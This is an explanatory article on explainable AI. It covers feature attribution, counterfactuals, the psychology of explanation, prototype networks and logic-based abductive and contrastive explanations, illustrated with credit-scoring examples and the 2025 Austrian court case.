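# Explainable AI that combines machine learning with logic, cognitive science and psychology

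## What does it mean to explain a learned model, and what are logic and the study of the mind meant to add?

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is the branch of computer science that tries to give people usable reasons for what AI systems produce. The difficulty lies mostly with learned models, whose behaviour comes from examples rather than a programmer's instructions. Neural networks, the most successful of these models, compute an answer through a very large number of small sums, none of which represents anything a person would recognise as a reason. Some researchers combine learned models with symbolic logic, in which every step of an argument is explicit and a machine can check it. Others draw on cognitive science and psychology, because explanations are meant for people, and it takes experiments to find out what people understand from them. All of this work raises two questions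 that are easy to confuse: whether an explanation is true of the model, and whether a person understands it.

A dispute in Austria raises both questions. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated the customer's credit standing too low. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had breached the EU's data protection regulation by failing to supply "meaningful information about the logic involved". A second court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the firm had to do in practice. The Court ruled in February 2025. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the customer can understand which personal data were used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough,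 and neither is a detailed step-by-step account of the procedure, according to the legal commentary *Explaining Credit Scores*. The Court suggested telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

Suppose that a neural network had produced such a score. The firm then has the customer's data as a row of numbers, a large table of weights, and a procedure for combining them. The procedure multiplies, adds and applies a simple function, layer by layer, until one number remains, then compares that number with a threshold. This is a complete account of the refusal, but the customer can't use it. The customer needs to know which facts counted, what would have to change, and whether there is a mistake to contest. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes "Why did the system deny me credit?" from "Why am I not credit-worthy?"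 A model can rely on facts that correlate with repayment but do not cause it, so a true answer to the first question may not answer the second.

### Faithful, comprehensible, or neither

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model actually computed. Comprehensibility is the degree to which a person can use the explanation to predict the model or do the task. The Court asked for both, but an explanation can have one without the other. *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) describes a hypothetical decision tree, a flowchart of tests, with thousands of nodes on hundreds of levels, printed for the user as an A0 poster. The poster shows exactly the paths the program takes, but hardly anyone would grasp the rationale. Martens and colleagues give an example of the opposite problem, a credit refusal that cites "employment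 stability" when the model doesn't use it. That reason is easy to follow, but an applicant who believed it might stay in the same job for another year, apply again, and get the same refusal.

A model is interpretable by design if a person can read the steps it takes to reach an answer. Decision trees and lists of rules are the standard examples, although the poster suggests that they can lose this benefit when they are large. A post-hoc explanation comes from a second procedure, applied to a trained model that was not designed to explain itself. Delvecchio, Molfetta and Moro (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, complain that researchers confuse methods whose rules constrain the output with methods that reconstruct a plausible route to the output afterwards, without affecting it.

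Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, note that authors use "explainability" and "interpretability" inconsistently, and that some treat "interpretability" and "comprehensibility" as synonyms. Engineers often also report fidelity, which measures how well a simple stand-in model reproduces the original model's outputs. Confalonieri, Coba and colleagues (2021), in *A historical perspective of explainable Artificial Intelligence*, warn that fidelity measures only this resemblance. If every low earner in a bank's records rents and nobody else does, a rule about renting can match every output of a network that looks only at income, yet give the wrong reason for those outputs.

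### Scores for features, and what would have changed the answer

Much post-hoc work consists of defining and computing the "importance" of an input feature. Feature attribution gives each feature a score for its contribution to a prediction. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) takes one case, makes many slightly altered copies, runs the black-box model on each copy, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula uses few features, and its coefficients are the scores. Confalonieri and colleagues show a house-price prediction that LIME explains with 5 of 14 features. They also note that where the model's boundary between yes and no is complicated, the formula needs more features to stay accurate, which makes it harder to read.

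SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. It fills in the features one at a time, records how much each one changes the model's expected output, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order. Take an invented credit score that averages 50 across all applicants. With only one applicant's income filled in, the expected score is 40; with only her debt, 45; with both, 30. Income changes the score by −10 if it is added first and by −15 if it is added second, so it gets the average, −12.5. Debt gets the average of −5 and −10, which is −7.5. The two add up to −20, the difference between her score and the average. With many features, there are too many orders to compute and software has to sample them, so two runs with different random seeds can list different features as important, one of the defects that Martens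 and colleagues catalogue. Logicians have a more basic objection, that even exact scores can misrank the features that determine a prediction.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. A common example is a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 who learns that £45,000 would have secured the loan. Confalonieri and colleagues say such explanations are always truthful about the model, and in a narrow sense they are, because anyone can check them by running the model on the altered input. But several counterfactuals can be true of the same model, and whoever gives the explanation can choose which to disclose. In one example from Martens and colleagues, the bank tells a woman that a higher income, ten more years in her job and a much smaller loan would together have brought approval, but doesn't tell her that changing her gender alone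 would have done so.

### Predicates, rules and entailment

Logic can show that a decision had to follow from given facts and rules, which is a stronger kind of reason than a score. A predicate is a property or relation that is true or false of particular things, as in *unpaid_debt(maria)* or *employs(bank, maria)*. A rule connects predicates with "if" and "then", as in "if an applicant has an unpaid debt and is under 21, then refuse the application". Logic programs mostly use rules of this form, called Horn clauses. A set of statements entails a conclusion when the conclusion is true in every possible situation where all the statements are true. This rule, together with *unpaid_debt(maria)* and *under_21(maria)*, entails that the bank refuses Maria, whatever her income or postcode. A computer or a patient reader can check that step. An attribution score shows that Maria's debt weighed heavily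 in the decision, but not that her debt and age were enough for a refusal.

Rules learned from data usually have exceptions. Baaj, Bouraoui and colleagues (2024), in *Synergies Between Machine Learning and Reasoning*, observe that a rule sorts cases into examples, counterexamples, and cases to which it does not apply, whereas in textbook logic "if A then B" counts as true whenever A is false. Suppose 10 of 100 applicants have an unpaid debt and the bank refuses 5 of those 10. The rule "if debt, then refuse" is right for half the applicants it applies to, but the textbook conditional is true for 95 of the 100, including the 90 who have no debt.

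### From MYCIN to DARPA

Explanation once seemed to take little extra work in expert systems, programs that reason with the rules of human specialists. MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on infections, held its medical knowledge as if-then rules. One rule was that if the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and anaerobic, there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is bacteroides. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, argued that experts and laypeople alike would more readily accept a program that could account for its actions. When MYCIN requested a fact, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule that needed it. Typing WHY again showed the goal behind that rule, and HOW showed the grounds for a conclusion. In one consultation, typing WHY three times led from a question about the patient's weakened defences, through steroid treatment, to the bacteria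 that might be causing meningitis.

These traces were in plain English and faithful, since they showed the rules MYCIN actually used. William Clancey, who worked on MYCIN, then built GUIDON, a program to teach medical students from the same rules. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey (1982) called it "completely surprising" how little the explanation facility could do for a student. His best-known case is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The rule is correct, but a student can't learn the reason by reading it. The drug binds in growing bone and blackens the permanent teeth, and MYCIN contained none of this information. It also contained no reason for the order of its questions, because it tried the rules for a given goal in numerical order.

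The problem was missing reasons, not falsehood or bad prose. A trace can show only the reasons a system contains, and the experts had left theirs out, often because they could no longer state them when asked. Clancey also noticed that false reasons can help learners. Medical students used the explanation "bacteria eat glucose" to remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis, even though research had discredited it. Later designers acted on this observation. Rex, an explanation program of the early 1990s, was separate from the expert system it explained and composed a story leading from the data to the conclusion without following the system's own steps. This makes an explanation easier to understand, but it may be less faithful to how the system reached its conclusion.

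Writing rules by hand was slow. Machine learning removed much of this work by finding patterns in data, but the resulting models had no explicit rules. Researchers soon tried to extract rules from them. Trepan, a method from 1995, runs many examples through a trained network and builds a decision tree from its outputs, without inspecting the network's internals.

Explanation again became the subject of a large research programme when DARPA, the US military's research agency, took it up. DARPA planned the programme in 2015, and the research ran from 2017 to 2021 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021). Its aim, quoted in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), was to let users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Appropriate trust includes trusting a system less where it is weak. Slides by the programme's manager, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence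 (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017), list users' questions such as "Why not something else?" and "How do I correct an error?". DARPA wanted more explainable models, better interfaces and an understanding of what makes an explanation psychologically effective (Gunning and Aha, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*). A literature review for the programme, *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), accordingly gives whole chapters to psychological theories and to evaluation with human participants.

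*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) surveyed user studies across explainable AI and found that they were still rather sparse and drew on hardly any work from the cognitive or social sciences.

### What each field is supposed to supply

Machine learning can handle raw text and images with comparatively little modelling by hand, but according to Baaj and colleagues it often lacks interpretability and typically cannot give strong guarantees. Reasoning systems are more transparent, but someone has to encode the knowledge they need, and they may scale badly. A neuro-symbolic system combines a neural network with explicit symbols and rules of reasoning, in the hope of keeping the strengths of both. Cognitive science adds an account of the person receiving the explanation. Its central concept here is the mental model, a person's working picture of how something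 behaves. Martens and colleagues define a good explanation as one that fits the recipient's mental model. Psychology adds experiments that can show when an explanation assumed to fit does not.

Researchers expect five benefits from these combinations:

1. Faithful reasons. If rules produce the answer, then printing the rules describes the computation.
2. Understanding. Rules and named properties resemble the reasons that people give one another. MYCIN's students are a warning against taking this for granted.
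3. The ability to correct the system. A bank that finds a bad rule can delete it, and no single weight in a network offers the same handle. Finzel (2025), in *Toward trustworthy AI with integrative explainable AI frameworks*, describes people exploring and revising models and their explanations in repeated rounds.
4. Learning from less data. Nobody needs thousands of examples to teach a program that minors cannot sign credit agreements if a rule can say so directly. Delvecchio and colleagues urge caution about the evidence, because developers of neuro-symbolic methods tend to test them on artificial tasks that suit the method.
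5. Guarantees. Entailment admits no exceptions, which is more than any fidelity percentage can offer. But the guarantee covers only what follows from the premises. If a network misreads a document and reports a debt that does not exist, the proof goes through just as smoothly.

### Measuring understanding

Researchers cannot establish the second benefit by inspecting the program, so they have to test people. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and predicts the model's output. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) describes this measure and related ones, such as predicting when the model will fail, or the length of the account that users give in their own words. A high score alone does not show that the explanation helped. If a bank's model refuses nine applicants in ten, a participant who always answers "refuse" scores 90 per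 cent, and one who knows banking may do well without reading any explanation. A useful study therefore compares people who saw the explanation with people who did not.

A separate measure is whether the person does the actual task better on new cases afterwards, alone or together with the system. The computer scientist Donald Michie used the term "ultra-strong machine learning" only for learning whose output improves the performance of the people who study it. The two measures can differ, since a clerk might predict every refusal by a bad credit model and become no better at judging credit.

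One of DARPA's projects took both kinds of measurement. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) reports a study in which people played a version of the video game StarCraft II alone, then with an AI helper, and then with the same helper after a system named CAMEL had given them explanations. Mental models and joint performance improved with the explanations. The researchers found no evidence of significant improvement without them, which matters because people might also learn the helper's habits just by playing with it. The explanations first had to correct what the researchers called "impressively wrong mental models".

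Asking people whether they understood an explanation takes much less effort than testing them, but it is weak evidence. Martens and colleagues describe an illusion of understanding, in which users believe they grasp a model's logic when they don't. An explanation that agrees with what they already think can cause this illusion. The applicant who read about "employment stability" would sincerely tick "I understand the decision". If asked what the same model would do with a low earner who has spent ten years in one job, she may well predict approval and be wrong, but a rating form doesn't test such predictions. Clancey (1993) arrived at a similar idea when he looked back on MYCIN in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*. He wrote that if he could start again, he would give the program to medical students before building GUIDON, and challenge them to find new cases in the clinic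 that it would get wrong and to explain why it failed.

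## What do people look for in an explanation, and how has that shaped AI explanations?

Clancey learned what students needed from an explanation only after MYCIN had failed to provide it. Philosophers and psychologists had studied the question for much longer, mostly without computers in mind. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 of their publications for AI researchers, who he thought mostly relied on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. He thought this could lead to failure, because the experts who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what a layperson will learn from an explanation of it. He drew four conclusions about everyday explanations, which are accounts of why one particular thing happened.

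People ask contrastive questions. They want to know why one thing happened rather than another, even if they mention only the thing that happened. Miller calls the unmentioned alternative the foil. An applicant who asks "Why did you refuse me?" may mean "rather than approve me", "rather than refuse my colleague, who earns the same", or "rather than offer me a smaller loan". The answers might be, respectively, her income, her debts, and a policy of never lending less than £5,000. SHAP scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this applicant and its average output, so the foil is always the average, which may not be the comparison she has in mind.

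People also expect an explanation to include only some of the causes. The full causes of a loan refusal include every payment the applicant ever missed, the past borrowers whose records went into the training data, and the bank's costs. People pick one or two causes and treat them as the explanation, and Miller stresses that cognitive biases influence the choice.

People find causal explanations more satisfying than statistical ones. Miller's point is that "people with two overdrafts often default" leaves the listener asking why they default, not that likelihood is irrelevant to whether an explanation is true. This preference is a problem for learned models, which, as Martens and colleagues observe, work with probabilities while their users expect clear causes.

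An explanation is also part of a conversation, and the explainer chooses what to mention based on what she thinks the listener already believes. A clerk who knows that the applicant is aware of her low income will talk about her debts instead. MYCIN allowed a crude version of this exchange by letting users ask WHY repeatedly.

All of this comes from research on how people explain things to each other. Miller offers it as a good starting point, and further experiments are needed to show whether it applies when a machine does the explaining.

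### The appeal of a single cause

When people choose between explanations, they tend to prefer those with fewer causes. In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) measured this bias using invented diseases on an invented planet, so that participants could not rely on medical knowledge. The participants, students at an elite university, read about Treda, an alien with sore minttels and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms, Morad's disease causes only the sore minttels, and a Humel infection causes only the spots. Asked for the most satisfying explanation without being told how common the diseases were, 96 per cent of participants chose Tritchet's syndrome alone.

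That could be plain good sense, because if all three diseases are equally rare, an alien is more likely to have one than two. So Lombrozo told another 144 people how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. The disease that caused both symptoms always affected 50. The other two varied across eight groups of 18 participants, and in some groups they were so common that Treda more probably had both. If 268 aliens have one disease and 280 have the other, and the two strike independently, then about 268 × 280 ÷ 750 = 100 aliens have both. That is twice as many as have the single disease. These are the results for five of the groups:

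| Aliens with the single disease | Aliens expected to have both others | Chance that the single disease is the cause, on these numbers alone | Participants who chose the single disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 94% | 94% |
| 50 | 56 | 47% | 89% |
| 50 | 73 | 40% | 61% |
| 50 | 100 | 33% | 67% |
| 50 | 504 | 9% | 39% |

Participants did respond to the numbers, but they started with a strong preference for the one-cause explanation. According to Lombrozo's statistical analysis, they behaved as a group like someone who considers that explanation about four times as likely as its rival before seeing any numbers (95 per cent confidence interval 2.3 to 6). In the group where the pair of diseases was twice as likely, this preference shifts the odds of the single disease from 1:2 to 4:2, a probability of 67 per cent, which matches the share of participants who chose it. Poor arithmetic does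 not explain the preference. When Lombrozo set a problem that needed the same kind of multiplication, 69 per cent solved it, and those who did were not significantly more likely than the rest to choose the pair.

The preference also affected how common people thought the single disease was. Lombrozo showed another 108 participants pictures of aliens with and without each disease, and afterwards asked how common each disease was. About 7 per cent of the aliens had the single disease. In the group where the pair was twice as likely, people who had nevertheless chosen the single disease estimated its frequency at 19 per cent on average, while those who had chosen the pair estimated it at 8 per cent. Participants did not misjudge the other two diseases in this way.

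Most of the effect disappeared when Lombrozo told participants that about 73 aliens had both diseases. Only 17 per cent then chose the single disease, compared with 61 per cent when participants had to work out the number. When asked for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one, 46 per cent still chose the single disease, a drop small enough to be chance. This complicates Miller's remark about probabilities, because a statistic about the whole explanation can change which reason people accept, even if they may not accept a statistic as a reason.

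People don't always prefer simple explanations. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, found the preference strongest in cases like Treda's, where either one cause or two could account for two separate effects. It was modest when one cause competed with two that jointly produced a single effect, and it reversed under a third causal arrangement. According to Neuroscience News, Vrantsidis concluded in later work with Lombrozo that people can make fewer errors of oversimplification by considering absent or unmentioned causes.

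### Overrating one's own understanding

A person who has picked an explanation may still overestimate how much she understands. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, their participants first rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote a step-by-step causal account of how four of the items work, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. They rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the items than before. The overestimate was larger for mechanisms than for national capitals, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta, so general overconfidence does not fully explain it.

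Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found the effect again in three preregistered studies with 607 people in total. One likely source of the effect is that "How does this work?" can mean either how to operate a device or how its mechanism works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people answer the easier question about use and mistake their answer for knowledge of the mechanism. A bank clerk who operates a scoring program every day could easily make this mistake.

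Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, tested whether trying to explain one thing changes how well people think they understand other things. They had 240 people rate their understanding of six devices, explain one of them, and then rate all six again. Ratings fell for all six devices, not only the one they had explained. People often give lower ratings the second time anyway, so two further experiments included a control group who copied out a text instead of explaining anything. Trying to explain one thing still made people report knowing less about unrelated things. For instance, they reported knowing less about how snow forms after trying to explain a zipper.

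Asking users to explain an AI model in their own words may therefore make them less confident that they understand it without showing which part they have wrong. Forward simulation is more informative because each wrong prediction concerns a particular case. The illusion may also grow. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* warns that people who can get instant answers from search engines or AI may believe they know what they can merely look up, and may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one if they trust its source.

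### The smallest change that flips the answer

When people imagine how things could have gone differently, they change some things more readily than others. Psychologists such as Ruth Byrne study which changes come to mind. Miller groups the research around four properties of an event: how abnormal it was, when it happened, whether somebody controlled or intended it, and whether it broke a social norm. Suppose an applicant took out an extra credit card last month and the bank then refused her application. She would naturally think "If only I hadn't taken that card", because taking it was recent, unusual for her and under her control. It would not come naturally to her to wish that the bank had trained its model on different borrowers, although that might also have changed the result.

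A counterfactual explanation of an AI decision is the same sort of statement, except that a program has to find the change by calculation. Write *x* for the applicant's data, *f* for the model and *x′* for an altered version of the data. The program solves this problem:

minimise *d*(*x*, *x′*) subject to *f*(*x′*) = the desired output

Here *d* measures how far the altered data *x′* are from the real data *x*. The problem is hard to solve exactly for a neural network, so a common approach is to minimise the sum λ(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*), where *y′* is the score the applicant needs. The first term grows as *f*(*x′*) moves away from that score, and the second grows as *x′* moves away from *x*. Raising λ gives the first term more weight, so the program can increase λ until the altered applicant passes.

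An invented model doubles the applicant's income in thousands of pounds, subtracts four times her debt in thousands, and approves scores of 50 or more. An applicant who earns £30,000 and owes £5,000 scores 60 − 20 = 40. She would reach 50 with £5,000 more income or £2,500 less debt. The debt change is smaller in pounds, but incomes usually vary more between people than debts do, so a program can divide each change by the feature's typical spread. If the spread is £10,000 for income and £2,000 for debt, the income change counts as 0.5 and the debt change as 1.25, so the applicant learns that an income of £35,000 would have brought approval.

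The best solution also depends on how the changes are added up. If *d* is the plain sum of the scaled changes, the best solution is the income change alone. If *d* is straight-line distance, which squares the changes before adding them, the best solution is about £4,310 more income and £345 less debt. Both explanations are true of the model, but the plain sum tends to produce explanations with fewer parts, which suits people's preference for one or two causes. Neither version rules out changes that nobody can make, such as being five years younger, so designers have to hold those features fixed.

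Martens and colleagues show why a counterfactual can be more useful than a list of scores. They imagine a refused loan applicant who receives the 100 most important features according to SHAP, when $200 more income would have secured the loan. They also point out a drawback for the bank, which reveals its threshold if it tells an applicant that she needed an income above $3,000.

A causal explanation of the same kind of refusal might be "because your income is only £30,000". This identifies the fact that mattered, but it would not help anyone predict the result for an applicant earning £34,000 or £36,000. The counterfactual lets a reader predict both results, but only if the debt stays at £5,000, and the reader may not notice this limit. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), who ran an online study with 200 people, wrote that it was unclear whether users know what information an explanation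 lacks.

The law has since moved towards this kind of explanation. In the Austrian credit case in 2025, the Court of Justice suggested an explanation very close to a counterfactual.

### "This looks like that"

People also give reasons by pointing to examples. Some psychologists think people recognise a bird by comparing it with a typical bird, or prototype, while others think they compare it with particular birds they remember. Prototype networks classify images in a similar way. The best known, ProtoPNet (2019), is closer to the theory of remembered examples despite its name, because its prototypes come from individual training images.

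*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) works through a small example with two species of penguin. The network first converts a photograph into a grid of four regions, each represented by a list of numbers. It also has five prototypes, learned in training and represented in the same way. It measures the distance from every region to every prototype and converts each distance into a similarity score, with smaller distances giving higher scores. For each prototype, it keeps only the highest score from the four regions. It then multiplies these five scores by learned weights, adds them up for each species, and predicts the species with the larger total.

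| Prototype | Best score, photo A | Best score, photo B | Weight for emperor penguin | Weight for royal penguin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 1 | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor yellow neck patch | 3 | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back, white belly | 1 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal beak | 8 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal yellow crests | 2 | 2 | 0 | 15 |

For photo A, the emperor penguin gets 10 + 30 + 7 = 47 and the royal penguin gets 5 + 80 + 30 = 115, so the network classifies the bird as a royal penguin. ProtoPNet's explanation consists of the prototypes with the highest scores, and the designer decides how many to show. If only one is shown, the explanation is that this part of the photo looks like that royal penguin's beak. Researchers often describe such networks as interpretable by design, because the network uses the similarity scores to produce its answer.

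In photo B, the royal beak is again the best match, with a score of 8, so the explanation would be the same. But the emperor penguin now gets 137 and the royal penguin 115, so the network classifies the bird as an emperor penguin instead. The beak was part of the reason for the network's answer on photo A, but it wasn't enough to determine that answer. Soria and colleagues therefore use logic to work out which similarity scores would guarantee the class.

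A second weakness is that the network doesn't supply words such as "beak", which Soria and colleagues added to make the example easy to follow. A real user sees two image patches and has to guess whether they are alike in shape, colour or lighting. Soria and colleagues cite research in which users found prototypes interpretable. That is compatible with the penguin problem, because a person can understand an incomplete reason.

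### Causal models of a game-playing agent

People ask a different sort of question about an agent, a program that takes a series of actions towards a goal. They ask "Why did you do that?", and the answer needs to say what the action was meant to achieve. Miller reports de Graaf and Malle's argument that people attribute human-like traits to artificial agents, and will therefore expect explanations in the terms they use for human behaviour.

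Prashan Madumal, Miller and colleagues designed explanations of this kind for agents that play StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players gather resources, build and fight. The agents learn by trial and error which actions tend to work in which situations, but they do not store reasons for choosing them. The researchers added a causal diagram. Its variables are quantities such as the number of workers, supply depots, barracks and soldiers, and its arrows show which actions affect which quantities. A person specifies the arrows, and a program then fits equations to them using data from the agent's play.

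The program answers "why?" by following the arrows from the action to the goal. It answers "why not?" by doing the same for the action in the question and comparing the two chains. If a player asks why the agent built a supply depot rather than a barracks, the answer might be that the depot raises the limit on soldiers, who can then destroy enemy units, whereas another barracks would add no soldiers while the limit holds. This answer is causal, uses the barracks as a foil, and mentions only a couple of steps.

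The diagram describes how actions affect the game, but the agent did not use it to choose its action. If the agent favours depots because of some accident in its training, the diagram will still give a plausible strategic reason. Rex, the expert-system explainer that composed its own story, had a similar weakness. The improvements that DARPA's CAMEL study found among StarCraft II players were in comprehensibility, and they do not show whether an explanation matches the agent's own computation.

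### When a satisfying explanation is false

The main objection to building explanations around human preferences is that people can prefer false explanations. Lombrozo's work supports this, since about four in ten of her participants favoured a cause that was ten times less likely than the alternative. Martens and colleagues describe a doctor who follows flawed treatment advice because the explanation matches the doctor's own mental model, even though the AI model's reasoning does not match it. If a company kept whichever explanations its users rated highest, it might keep "employment stability" whether or not the credit model used it.

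One reply is to use people's preferences only to choose among faithful explanations. The program would first discard every statement that is false of the model, and then apply Miller's findings to the rest. In the loan example, it would discard "employment stability" and keep both the change in income alone and the mixed change, and the bank could show the shorter one. This is consistent with Miller's survey, since he accepts that truth and likelihood matter in an explanation.

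This seems right, but true statements can also mislead. The bank said nothing false when it cited income and job tenure but left out gender, and a network's display of a royal beak isn't false either. Lombrozo's participants mostly gave up the simple explanation once they saw how often the complex one held, so it might help if a prototype network reported how often its best match occurs with each species. And if explanation is a conversation, the person who receives it should be able to choose the foil. An applicant who suspects discrimination could ask whether a man with her record would have got the loan, and the bank could run the model on that input and tell her.

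## Can logic prove which inputs settled a prediction?

A bank can check one altered application by running its model once. It is harder to check whether an applicant's income and debts were enough for a refusal, whatever the rest of her record, because that claim covers every possible applicant with the same income and debts. If the model also reads 30 yes-or-no features, there are more than a billion such applicants. Since about 2018, researchers in a field called formal explainable AI have checked such claims by translating the model into logical formulas. A program called a solver then either proves the claim or finds a possible applicant with the same income and debts whom the model would approve.

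### Enough to guarantee the answer, enough to change it

An invented model uses three yes-or-no features of a loan applicant. Feature *x*₁ is 1 if the applicant's income is above the bank's minimum, *x*₂ is 1 if the applicant has a guarantor, and *x*₃ is 1 if the applicant is a man. The model approves when "*x*₁ and (*x*₂ or *x*₃)" is true, so it requires a guarantor only from women. A man with an income above the minimum and a guarantor has the input (1, 1, 1), and the model approves him.

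An abductive explanation (AXp) is a minimal set of input features whose values alone guarantee the prediction. Write κ for the model, *v* for the input and *F* for the input space, which contains every combination of values that the features' ranges allow. A set *X* of features guarantees the prediction when

for every *x* in *F*: if *xᵢ* = *vᵢ* for all *i* in *X*, then κ(*x*) = κ(*v*)

and *X* is an AXp if this fails as soon as any feature leaves the set. The man has two AXps. His income and his guarantor, {*x*₁, *x*₂}, guarantee approval for anyone who shares them, and so do his income and his sex, {*x*₁, *x*₃}. Income alone is not enough, because the model refuses a woman with that income and no guarantor.

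A formal contrastive explanation (CXp) is a minimal set of features that, if allowed to change, can change the prediction. A set *Y* can change the prediction when

for some *x* in *F*: *xᵢ* = *vᵢ* for all *i* outside *Y*, and κ(*x*) ≠ κ(*v*)

The man's CXps are {*x*₁} and {*x*₂, *x*₃}. His application would be rejected if he had a low income, or if he were a woman without a guarantor. Despite the name, a CXp has no particular foil of the kind Miller described, because any other output counts as a change.

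The AXps and CXps determine each other. A hitting set of a family of sets shares at least one member with every set in the family, and it is minimal if removing any member would stop it from doing so. The minimal hitting sets of the CXps {*x*₁} and {*x*₂, *x*₃} are {*x*₁, *x*₂} and {*x*₁, *x*₃}, which are the AXps, and the minimal hitting sets of the AXps are the CXps. To see why, suppose a set of fixed features has none in common with some CXp. Every feature in that CXp is then free, so the prediction can change. Conversely, if fixing a set of features doesn't guarantee the prediction, the features outside the set must include a whole CXp, so the set is not a hitting set. The idea goes back to Raymond Reiter's work in the 1980s on diagnosing faulty systems. According to Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, it plays a key role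 in listing all the explanations of a prediction.

A full list matters because one AXp can omit a feature that another contains. The bank could truthfully tell the man that his income and his guarantor settled the decision, without mentioning that his income and being a man would also have settled it. Logicians call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one AXp and therefore, by the duality, to at least one CXp. An auditor who suspects discrimination should therefore check whether *any* AXp contains the applicant's sex, not just the one the bank offers.

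A CXp also doesn't show which new values would change the result. If a refused applicant's CXp is {income}, some other income would change the result, but not every other income would. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, define a stronger explanation that gives the new values, names the old values that must stay the same, and guarantees a different outcome for every input that meets both conditions. For a woman with a good income and no guarantor, it would be "find a guarantor, and keep your income above the minimum". Ordinary counterfactuals leave out the condition about income. The method starts from a CXp and an altered input that gets the other answer, then computes an AXp of that altered input. The changed features in this AXp become the advice, and the unchanged ones become the conditions.

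### Freeing one feature at a time

To find one AXp, a program fixes every feature at its actual value and then tries to free the features one by one. Each time, it asks a solver whether the prediction can now change. If it can, the program fixes the feature again, and otherwise it leaves the feature free. For the man's approval, the steps are:

1. Free *x*₁. The model would refuse him if his income were low, so fix *x*₁ again.
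2. Free *x*₂. He has a good income and is a man, so the model approves him with or without a guarantor. Leave *x*₂ free.
3. Free *x*₃ as well. The model would refuse a woman with no guarantor, so fix *x*₃ again.

The result is {*x*₁, *x*₃}. If the program had tried *x*₃ before *x*₂, it would have found {*x*₁, *x*₂}. One pass is enough because freeing a feature can only add possible inputs, so any feature the program had to keep is still necessary after it frees others.

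The result is minimal, but it may not be the smallest AXp. Suppose another model approves when "(*x*₁ and *x*₂) or *x*₃" is true. For the input (1, 1, 1), *x*₃ alone guarantees approval, but a program that frees *x*₃ first returns {*x*₁, *x*₂}.

For a neural network, the solver works with equations and inequalities. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) studies networks in which each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum and outputs it, or outputs zero if the sum is negative. Linear inequalities can express this with one extra variable per neuron, which is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. The solver then searches for an input that keeps the fixed features, satisfies all the inequalities and gets a different class. If there is no such input, the fixed features guarantee the prediction. The on/off variables make the search slow, since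 50 neurons have 2⁵⁰ possible on/off patterns.

Gomes and colleagues shorten the search with bound propagation, which sends ranges of numbers through the network instead of single numbers. Their example network has two inputs, *a* between 0 and 0.7 and *b* between 0.2 and 0.5. One hidden neuron computes *a* + *b* and the other computes *a* − *b*, or zero if that is negative. The first output adds the two hidden values, and the second output subtracts the second hidden value from the first. If *a* is 0.7 and *b* is 0.2, the outputs are 1.4 and 0.4, so the network predicts the first class.

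When *b* is free, one hidden value lies between 0.9 and 1.2 and the other between 0.2 and 0.5, so the first output is at least 1.1 and the second is at most 1.0. The network therefore predicts the first class whatever *b* is, and the program can leave *b* free without calling the solver. If it frees *a* instead, the two output ranges overlap. The overlap doesn't show whether the prediction can change, because the ranges can be wider than the values the outputs really take, so the program has to call the solver. The ranges still help the solver, because they often show that a neuron is always on or always off, which removes one of the slow variables.

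### The cost of a proof

Gomes and colleagues timed both methods on a laptop. These are some of their results:

| Data (number of features) | Network | Inputs explained | Solver only | With bound propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers (4) | 6 layers, 6 neurons each | 15 | 1.3 s | 1.8 s |
| Sonar signals (60) | 8 layers, 12 neurons each | 21 | 161 s | 59 s |
| Small images of digits (64) | 6 layers, 12 neurons each | 180 | 3,505 s | 376 s |
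| Larger images of digits (784) | 4 layers, 8 neurons each | 20 | 1,456 s | 2,444 s |
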